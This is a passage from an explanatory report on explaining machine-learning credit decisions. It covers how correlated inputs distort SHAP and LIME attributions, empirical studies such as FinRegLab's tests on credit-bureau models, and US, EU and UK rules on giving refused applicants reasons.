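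Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more critical. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they argue that the game behind Shapley values doesn't match what people want from an explanation, and advise against using them except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when used for the right purpose. That is a fair answer to the charge that having two versions is a fatal flaw, but a person who reads "−10" may still not know which version it came from or what follows from it.

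*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. It lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional version, although they argued against it.

### What correlation does to the tests

Correlated inputs should reduce people's accuracy least when they predict outputs for new, real cases. The original loan model and the version with three usage inputs make nearly the same decisions, so someone who has learned that high card usage leads to refusal will predict both equally well.

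What-if questions are harder to ask properly. Suppose researchers show participants the refused applicant, who is at 80 on all three usage inputs, and ask whether the lender would approve if peak usage were 45. The formula gives

$$20 + 0.5 \times 40 - \tfrac{0.4}{3} \times (80 + 80 + 45) \approx 12.7$$

so the "correct" answer is no. But nobody can have a peak of 45 and an average of 80. A participant who notices this will assume that current and average usage are at most 45 too, work out a score of at least 22, and answer yes. The researchers would mark that answer wrong, although it is the right answer for every real person with this income and a peak of 45.

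Asking about an action instead of a single input avoids describing a person whose inputs couldn't occur together, but someone then has to work out how the action changes every input over time. A single-input attribution doesn't show those changes or the resulting scores. If the applicant cuts usage to 45 and keeps it there, current usage falls at once, the average falls over three months, and the peak stays at 80 until the last month at 80 drops out of the record. The score is 14.2 after one month, 15.8 after two and 22 after three.

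The question of which input matters most may have no single right answer. In the version with three usage inputs, "income" is right if each input is counted separately, and "card usage" is right if the three are counted together. With the unused copy, the answer depends on which version of Shapley values is used. Sixt and colleagues could avoid this problem because they generated their block animals themselves. Researchers with real credit records can change one input in the file, but they may then be measuring the model's response to a person who couldn't exist.

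When inputs are correlated, some combinations rarely occur in the training data, such as an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model learns little about these combinations, so its errors are more likely to occur there. An attribution doesn't show that a combination is unusual, because it gives a number for each input and none for the combination. Randomly chosen test cases will seldom include unusual combinations, so researchers have to find or invent them.

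### How many inputs people have been tested on

Most experiments with people have used far fewer inputs than a large credit model does. The table lists the main experiments in which the inputs were facts in a record.

| Study | Model's output | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 2 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Apartment price | 2 or 8 |
| Jalali and colleagues | Apartment price class | 5 |
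| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Class of wine or mushroom | 6 |
| Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi | Score for a higher credit limit | 6 |
| Chromik and colleagues | Risk of loan default | 7 |

The fraud analysts worked with a real company's model, but each explanation they saw listed only six inputs, which left little room for near-duplicates.

No experiment with people seems to have varied only how strongly the inputs are correlated. The apartment experiments come closest, since they included a case that broke a familiar correlation, but everyone saw the same apartments. Researchers could easily test the effect of correlation by teaching one group the loan model with a single usage input and another group the version with three, using the same applicants and nearly the same decisions. Both groups would then predict new decisions, answer what-if questions about actions and say what mattered most.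 Based on the arithmetic, many people in the second group would probably blame income, but this is untested, and people may add up related inputs in their heads.

### Explaining credit models with 652 inputs

The largest test of explanations on realistic credit models had no lay participants. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, ran it with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University and first published the results in 2022. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) gives the updated results.

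The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted whether a person would seriously default on a card or go bankrupt within two years, as about 15% did. The researchers built two simpler models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using 44 inputs selected with Lasso. They also built two complex models using all 652 inputs, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

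Many of the 652 inputs are correlated by construction. They include balances, limits and late payments for several loan types and time periods, plus separate markers for missing and extreme values. The extra inputs helped with prediction. Given a randomly chosen defaulter and non-defaulter, the XGBoost model assigns the defaulter the higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

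The researchers treated a predicted risk above 10% as a refusal and picked 3,000 refused applicants. Nine explanation tools, five from companies and four built by the researchers from open-source software, each listed four inputs as the reasons for each refusal. Six tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools picked the inputs that had raised the predicted risk most. The other two ranked inputs by absolute size, so an input that had lowered the applicant's predicted risk could be listed as a reason for the refusal.

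Nobody knew the model's true reasons for a refusal, so the researchers used two indirect tests of the explanations' fidelity. In the neighbour test, they found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model accepted that person. If the four inputs drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the change test, they moved the four inputs in a favourable direction, within the range seen in the data, and recalculated the risk. They ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

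| Source of the four inputs | 652 inputs: neighbours accepted | 652 inputs: accepted after change | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: accepted after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by increase in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool scores low for neighbours and high for changes. On the complex models, SHAP, ranked this way, did well in the neighbour test, while LIME was only slightly better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, which suits it because LIME fits straight lines.

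The researchers also tested whether the tools could distinguish an important input from others correlated with it. For each input a tool named, they changed the most correlated input instead. On the complex models, changing the inputs named by the four better SHAP tools always lowered the risk more than changing the correlated inputs did. For LIME, this was true only a little over half the time.

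Yet even with these SHAP tools, changing the named inputs got only 13% of people accepted. Blattner and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to correlation. A neighbour who matches on four inputs tends to match on dozens of related ones too, whereas the change test moves four inputs and leaves the related ones unchanged. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each has little weight. Many of the 3,000 people were also so far above the 10% line that changing four inputs could not have got them accepted.

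The two tests also favour different kinds of explanation. A tool that picked out the copy of card usage that the model doesn't use would pass the neighbour test, since anyone who matches on the copy also matches on card usage, but it would fail the change test. So the neighbour test is closer to "true to the data" and the change test to "true to the model". The SHAP tools succeeded in both, which is better evidence than either result alone.

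To measure consistency, the researchers counted how many of the four inputs two tools had in common for the same applicant. The four better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models, while LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, and counted matching categories instead, agreement among the better SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 2.3.

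Blattner and colleagues say that such grouping resolves most of the disagreement among the better tools, but their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping, which had four categories of loan product. That grouping raised agreement from 1.8 to 3.1 of four reasons, while grouping into 14 categories raised it only to 2.3. Some of the rise is automatic, because fewer categories leave less room to differ. Agreement among the LIME tools, which had done poorly on fidelity, rose from 0.3 to 1.5.

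The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of tool. When the same SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the reasons matched on average, although the two models were about equally accurate. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person and give mostly different reasons, even if both explained their models correctly.

**Usability.** Companies also had to propose changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant accepted within a year. They knew which inputs could change in that time and how much each typically changed.

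| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants accepted | Changes beyond any seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool got 98% of applicants accepted by the XGBoost model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. At the other end, a tool that kept to four changes got 7% accepted. For the logistic regression, the most successful tool got every applicant accepted with four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any seen in the data over a year.

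Making the 235 listed changes may take fewer than 235 separate actions, since paying off one card could alter dozens of balances, ratios and averages at once. But the companies had no information about which inputs tend to move together, so the test can't show how many actions would be needed. The test could also be too optimistic, for example when someone pays off a card by taking out a personal loan. Blattner and colleagues conclude that predicting the effect of an applicant's behaviour requires knowing how the inputs cause one another, which the credit data alone can't show.

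The proposed changes overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, the list of changes and the list of reasons typically had one input in common, and for over a third of applicants they had none. This is not necessarily a fault, because the causes of a refusal can differ from the easiest way to reverse it. However, a person who receives only the reasons may mistake them for advice on how to reverse the refusal.

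These results are about inputs with technical names, some of which the credit bureau had hidden even from the companies. The study didn't test the step in which a lender turns these inputs into readable reasons, and its results don't show what a refused applicant would have understood.

### Whether the reasons survive retraining

Lenders periodically retrain their models, which may change the reasons for refusals even if the decisions hardly change. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the same records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. For each model, they ranked 79 inputs by their total SHAP values over all accounts.

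The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Ranks in the middle varied a great deal. One input, which records whether the customer was carrying a balance in August 2005, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 overall, partly because the wide gap between strong and useless inputs hides the movement in between.

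If a lender had reported the top four inputs for each of the 100 models, three of the four would nearly always have been the same. The list would have included the size of the September payment for 78 models and the size of the August payment for 5.

Correlation is a plausible cause of the movement, since the inputs include six monthly bills, six monthly payments and repayment status for the same months. When two inputs carry similar information, which one a tree uses can depend on chance. But Lin and Wang didn't vary correlation, so this is a guess. They also ranked inputs over all accounts rather than for each person, and the reasons for one person's prediction could be less stable than these averages.

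### Grouping, recoding and constraining inputs

The most direct remedy is to explain groups of inputs. In the loan example, adding the three values of −6.7 gives −20 for card usage, which ranks it above income again. Aas and colleagues propose combining the Shapley values of inputs that depend on one another. *groupShapley* (2021) instead calculates Shapley values for whole groups. The two methods give the same answer for the loan formula but can differ when inputs in different groups interact. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) propose a similar score for groups in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*. It is based on correlation with the output and is meant to avoid counting shared information twice.

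The top reason can depend on how someone chooses the groups. A lender that combined income and years in the same job into "financial stability" might find that this group outweighs card usage. People will probably understand groups based on everyday meaning, but such a group may mix inputs that an applicant can change with inputs they can't. Groups based on correlation may have no natural name. Blattner and colleagues see promise in grouping but didn't test it as an explanation, and nobody appears to have tested whether it helps people anticipate what a model with many correlated inputs will do.

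Basu and Maji correct the values of single inputs instead. In their house-price example, the original input and its near-copy each got back roughly the full value that the original had alone. In the loan example, a similar correction would give each usage input about −20. The ranking would be sensible again, but the values would add up to −70, although the applicant is only 30 points below average.

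Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest rebuilding models around independent quantities, for which interventional and observational values agree. The lender could replace average and peak usage with their differences from current usage:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 0.4 \times \text{current} - \tfrac{0.4}{3} \times (\text{average} - \text{current}) - \tfrac{0.4}{3} \times (\text{peak} - \text{current})$$

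This is the same formula rewritten, so every applicant gets the same score. Both differences are zero for the refused applicant and close to zero for the average applicant, so current usage gets about −20 and the differences get almost nothing. The recoding makes the explanation clearer, but it also lets a lender change the top reason for a refusal without changing any decision, which should worry anyone who audits explanations.

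A model with fewer inputs has fewer correlations to account for. In the FinRegLab study, companies found it much easier to propose successful changes for the models with 44 inputs, though these models predicted less well. That loss of accuracy may be avoidable, since one company built a model with only 20 inputs, and all six company models ranked the defaulter as riskier than the non-defaulter at least 84% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression and 87% for XGBoost. But when a program keeps only one of several near-identical inputs, the choice may be nearly arbitrary, which would make the reason given to the applicant nearly arbitrary too.

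Removing a fixed list of suspect inputs works less well. In a shorter paper on the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tried to make the credit models fairer by dropping the inputs that explanations had linked most strongly to differences between groups, such as racial minorities and other applicants. Accuracy fell significantly and fairness hardly improved, probably because correlated inputs that remained in the models carried much of the same information.

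Lenders can also constrain a model so that its output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Without this constraint, correlated inputs can get weights with opposite signs. Because current and average usage are almost equal, a linear model that uses just these two could give them weights of −0.7 and +0.3 and predict nearly as well as one with −0.2 and −0.2. The refused applicant's attributions would then be −35 for current usage and +15 for average usage, as if a long record of heavy borrowing had helped. Basu and Maji left linear models out of their experiment because correlation makes such weights unstable. If the model is constrained so that more usage can never raise the score, people who assume that borrowing less won't hurt them would be right about the model. Related inputs would still split the attribution between them, so income could still have the largest one.

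## What lenders must tell people about automated credit decisions

The explanation a refused applicant receives depends largely on the law where they live, and it seldom includes a chart of SHAP values. US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. In the European Union, an older right concerns how an automated system used someone's data, and newer rules add an explanation of the credit assessment itself. None of these laws prescribes an explanation method or requires lenders to test their explanations with people.

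### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and since 1976 it has required them to give reasons for adverse credit decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, sets out the details in Regulation B.

The duty begins with an "adverse action", which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* defines as refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, or turning down a request for a higher limit. Offering a smaller loan is not an adverse action if the applicant takes it. The definition also excludes steps a lender takes because a customer has defaulted on the account, and refusals of a type of credit the lender doesn't offer.

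The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all of this information orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

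The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell someone that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The refused applicant in the loan example scored 8 and needed 20. A letter with only those two numbers would be accurate but wouldn't meet the requirement, because it leaves out what lowered the score.

The Bureau's official commentary, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds the rules that affect models most:

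- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
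- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

The third rule limits what an applicant can learn from the notice. The reason "length of residence" doesn't indicate whether a longer residence helps or hurts, and an applicant who has lived at one address for 20 years might guess wrong.

Some lenders combine a model with human review. If the model's score leads to the refusal, the reasons the lender gives must come from the model's factors. If the applicant passes that stage but a loan officer refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. An applicant with a middling score whom an officer reviews and refuses should get reasons from both stages. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

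### Two approved ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

In the loan formula, the refused applicant's income of 40 adds 20 points and their card usage of 80 subtracts 32. The average applicant has an income of 60 and card usage of 30. Suppose people who only just passed also have an average income of 60, but their average card usage is 72, which gives them a score of 21.2.

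| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants | Shortfall | Applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | **10** | 30 | **10** |
| Card usage | −32 | −12 | **20** | −28.8 | **3.2** |

The main reason is card usage when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income when the comparison is with those who just passed. The formula and the decision are the same in both cases, and the commentary accepts both methods. The lender would probably list both factors if there were only two, but with dozens, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant reads about.

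The shortfalls against all applicants are the same size as the refused applicant's Shapley values, which also depend on the comparison group.

Both methods assume that every factor has its own points. In a large tree-based model, the effect of one input can depend on many others, so there are no separate points to compare. The commentary also accepts any method that produces "substantially similar" results, and a lender could argue that SHAP does. But the Bureau doesn't mention SHAP or LIME there, and it sets no numerical standard for how closely an explanation must match the model. Two of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested would still be hard to defend, because they could list inputs that had counted in the applicant's favour.

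### The sample form

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters for Regulation B. A lender satisfies the duty to state reasons by using the right form properly. The best-known form is a checklist of 23 common reasons, such as "length of employment", "limited credit experience" and "bankruptcy", followed by a space for "other". A second form, for credit scoring, states that the lender gives points to various items of information. Its example reasons include "type of occupation" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report".

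The checklist has no entry for the share of a card limit that someone has used. The closest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", but the loan formula doesn't compare debts with income. Ticking that box for the refused applicant would break the rules, because under the appendix lenders can't choose the closest reason if it isn't the factor they used. The lender should write something like "proportion of card limit used" in the space for other reasons, or add it to the list.

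In a similar example from the appendix, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references". A lender that treats the two kinds as distinct factors should disclose them separately as appropriate.

That advice is awkward for lenders whose models contain many overlapping inputs. Grouping related inputs can make an explanation clearer, as in the example of the three card usage measures, but a group's name is less specific than its members' names. "Card usage" would probably be specific enough for current, average and peak usage, since it describes what all three measure, but "credit history" would be much harder to justify. The regulation gives no rule for deciding when a group name is too vague.

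### Key factors behind a credit bureau's score

Many lenders also buy a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people separate rights when someone uses such a score against them. The lender must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The sample letters also have spaces for the date of the score and the range of possible scores, and they tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy of the bureau's report and dispute mistakes in it.

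The Act defines key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, listed in order of importance. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to rank their reasons for refusing credit. An applicant can therefore take the first key factor as the most important, but can't assume the same about the first reason for refusal.

The two lists can also differ because one explains the bureau score and the other explains the refusal. Suppose the refused applicant's score fell mainly because of a late payment and several recent inquiries, but the lender refused them because of income and card usage, which it weighed in its own formula. The letter would give the late payment and the inquiries as key factors, and income and card usage as reasons for the refusal. Under the commentary, the first list can't replace the second. It also isn't enough for the lender to say that it consulted a credit report.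 If it refused someone because of overdue debts in that report, it must give those debts as a reason.

The FCRA requires notice from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. ECOA's duty to give reasons applies only to creditors.

### What the two circulars added

The notice rules don't mention machine learning. The Bureau addressed it in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

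The first, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), addresses lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded that these lenders, like all others, must give specific and accurate reasons, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. A lender can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model.

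The Bureau based this partly on why Congress created the duty. Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who know the reasons for a decision can try to improve their credit or point out a mistake the lender relied on, but inaccurate reasons don't help them do either.

In a note to the circular, the Bureau wrote that explanation methods applied to a finished model, such as SHAP and LIME, are approximations. It said lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This was the most direct official statement on the methods in this field, but the Bureau didn't describe an acceptable test or set a maximum error. It also oversimplified by calling every such method an approximation, since Shapley values can be exact for a small formula.

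In the second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Bureau turned to lenders that fill in the sample checklist even when none of its reasons fits. It repeated that a lender must change the form or use the space for other reasons, and gave two examples of what would be too vague:

- An algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender thinks of profession as a sign of future earnings.
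- A lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably not be enough either. The lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

The Bureau argued that specific reasons matter more when lenders use data that applicants wouldn't expect. Applicants can guess how missed payments affect a loan application, but they are unlikely to guess that their choice of shop affects it too. Since the lender doesn't have to explain the connection, the named factor may be their only clue.

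### Whether the circulars still stand

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives the same date for both.

The Bureau gave three general reasons for withdrawing the circulars. It now wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance. It is also cutting its own enforcement to what statutes require, so it has less need for guidance. And it doesn't believe anyone relied on the documents in a way that would justify keeping them. The Bureau argued that much of its past guidance had gone further than the law allowed, but it didn't single out either of these circulars. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" while its review continues.

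The withdrawal didn't change the duty. The Bureau said in the second circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on lenders and give applicants no enforceable rights. They explained how the Bureau read the law and intended to enforce it. Much of what they covered also appears in rules that remain in place.

| Point | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | Binding law |
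| Give the principal reasons, and more than "your score was too low" | Regulation B | Binding law |
| Describe the factors actually scored | Official commentary | In place as the Bureau's official interpretation |
| Don't tick the closest box on the form | Appendix C to Regulation B | In place |
| Complexity is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, but Regulation B has no exception for complex models |
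| Check the accuracy of methods such as SHAP | Note to circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, and now implied only by the rule on accuracy |
| "Insufficient projected income" is too vague for a refusal based on profession | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn, and now a matter of argument |

The official commentary isn't part of the statute, but it has more weight than a circular because ECOA protects lenders from liability if they follow it in good faith.

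The withdrawal matters most in disputed cases. Giving no specific reasons is still clearly illegal, but a lender that writes "purchasing history" has a better chance of defending itself because no current Bureau guidance calls that reason too vague. The Bureau is also less likely to bring the case. Other federal agencies and the states can still enforce consumer finance law, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

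### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025 and adopted them in April 2026, but they do not cover the duty to give reasons. According to the official summary of the rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the changes took effect on July 21, 2026 and cover three subjects: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

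Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another even though nobody intended it to. Regulation B used to recognise this as possible discrimination under the "effects test". The amended regulation states that ECOA doesn't provide for that test.

This can affect how useful a notice is to an applicant. Suppose a lender names "type of occupation" as a reason, and that factor mostly excludes women. Before July 2026, the applicant could have argued under Regulation B that the factor had an unlawful effect, and the lender would have had to justify it. Under the amended rule, an applicant with the same notice would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

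Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May 2026 to overturn the changes. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. The judge's timetable for written arguments runs to January 12, 2027.

According to a summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small business loans. The change affects only what lenders send to the CFPB, so business applicants keep their right to a statement of reasons.

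### The European right to information about the logic involved

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

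Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. If the organisation makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. It normally has a month to answer.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights itself. "The logic involved" could mean a general description of the system, the same for every applicant, or an account of how it treated one person. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind courts in all member states, have largely settled the question.

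#### SCHUFA and who makes the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal what information it used and how much weight each item had, because it regarded this as a trade secret.

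SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. If that was right, SCHUFA had no duty under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have had one, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could have asked both companies without getting a useful answer.

The Court closed this gap in its judgment of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21), when it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

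How the ruling applies to each new case depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score, which is a question of fact. If a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several and sometimes overrules it, the bureau may fall outside Article 22. A signature from an officer who always follows the score should not be enough to take the bureau outside Article 22.

In the US, the lender must give applicants its own reasons for the decision and the key factors behind the credit bureau's score. The US sample letters say that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the specific reasons for it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, European applicants can go to the bureau itself, because it may have effectively made the decision.

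#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and what counts as an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it, and an Austrian court later found that the company had not done enough. When the customer tried to enforce that finding, the city of Vienna refused, saying the company had already complied. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what the law requires.

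The clearest ruling so far is the judgment of February 27, 2025 (case C-203/22). Under this ruling, a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. It should show the person which of their data the company used and how, so that they can contest the decision.

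The Court held that giving someone a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because the person wouldn't understand it, even if it were complete and accurate. The Court also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The CFPB had told US lenders something similar in 2022.

It then said that a court might find an explanation sufficiently clear if the company told the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. Wachter and colleagues had proposed such explanations in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind.

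The Court presented this as one possibility for national courts to consider, so people don't have a general right to a counterfactual. It also didn't specify how many changes a company should describe, or whether the person must be able to make them. Either lower card usage or a higher income would have led to approval for the refused loan applicant, and the company could choose which to mention.

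The Court also held that the GDPR conflicts with an Austrian rule that, as a general rule, denied people access to information when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

### The new right for European borrowers

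The GDPR covers every kind of automated decision, while the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is specifically about lending. Member states had to write the directive into national law by November 20, 2025, and must apply those laws from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, which have their own directive.

Under Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, the chance to give their own point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision.

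The word "involves" makes the right broader than the one in the GDPR, because it applies even when the machine doesn't decide alone. If a model scores an application before a loan officer looks at it, the applicant can ask for an explanation without having to show how strongly the officer relied on the score. The right is also against the lender, so the consumer doesn't have to work out which company really made the decision.

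When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. If the decision involved automated processing, the lender must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to a human assessment. If the refusal came from checking a credit database, the lender must give the result of the check, details of the database and the categories of data it considered. The lender must provide this information without being asked, but only has to give the fuller explanation if the consumer requests it.

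The right is too new for courts to have settled what "clear and comprehensible" means. They will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, since the directive also refers to the logic of the processing. National laws may differ. In a country that missed the deadline, a consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", with an exception for fraud detection. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision based on such a system the right to ask the organisation that used it for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety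 or fundamental rights.

Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the directive and the GDPR will usually take precedence for an ordinary consumer loan. Article 86 could matter more for credit outside the directive's scope, such as a mortgage that a loan officer refused after seeing a model's score.

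Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk, and without those it is doubtful whether Article 86 applies to any system. Whether a refused applicant can use the article before December 2027 therefore depends on the final wording of the amendment.

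### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make significant decisions without human involvement in more situations, though the limits are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records.

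In return, lenders must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human being to intervene. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings don't bind British courts, because they came after the UK left the EU's legal system, but judges can take them into account. A British applicant might therefore get the same kind of explanation as an Austrian one, but can be less sure of getting it.

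### What a person receives under each rule

Together, the laws require lenders to give people the reasons for a decision, a description of the procedure, and the effect a change in their data would have. The table shows where each rule requires this information.

| Rule | Reasons | Procedure | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons | Not required | Not required |
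| FCRA | Key factors behind the bureau's score, in order | Not required | Not required |
| GDPR | Which data the company used and how | Yes, in understandable form | One possible way to explain |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the credit assessment | Yes, including its logic and risks | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The part the system played | Not specified |
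| UK data protection law | Information about the decision | Yes, on request | Not specified |

In the United States, a lawful notice to the refused loan applicant could be as short as "proportion of card limit used; income". It arrives within 30 days, unless the lender makes the applicant ask for the reasons. The applicant doesn't learn the score of 8 or the pass mark of 20, and the lender doesn't have to say that income was too low or card usage too high.

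A European lender answering a request could write that it had calculated a score from the applicant's income and card usage, that higher usage lowers the score, and that the applicant would have got the loan with usage of 50% instead of 80%. This is more useful than the American letter to someone who wants to know what to change. But the applicant has to know about the right to ask and use it, and a lender could try to comply with a much vaguer description of its procedure. The American rule guarantees less information, but compliance is easier to check because the letter either names specific factors or doesn't.

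None of the rules clearly requires lenders to tell applicants what they could do to get approved. A lender can truthfully tell someone that ten more years of credit history would have got them the loan, even though nobody can build that up in time for their next application.

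## Would a credit notice pass the tests?

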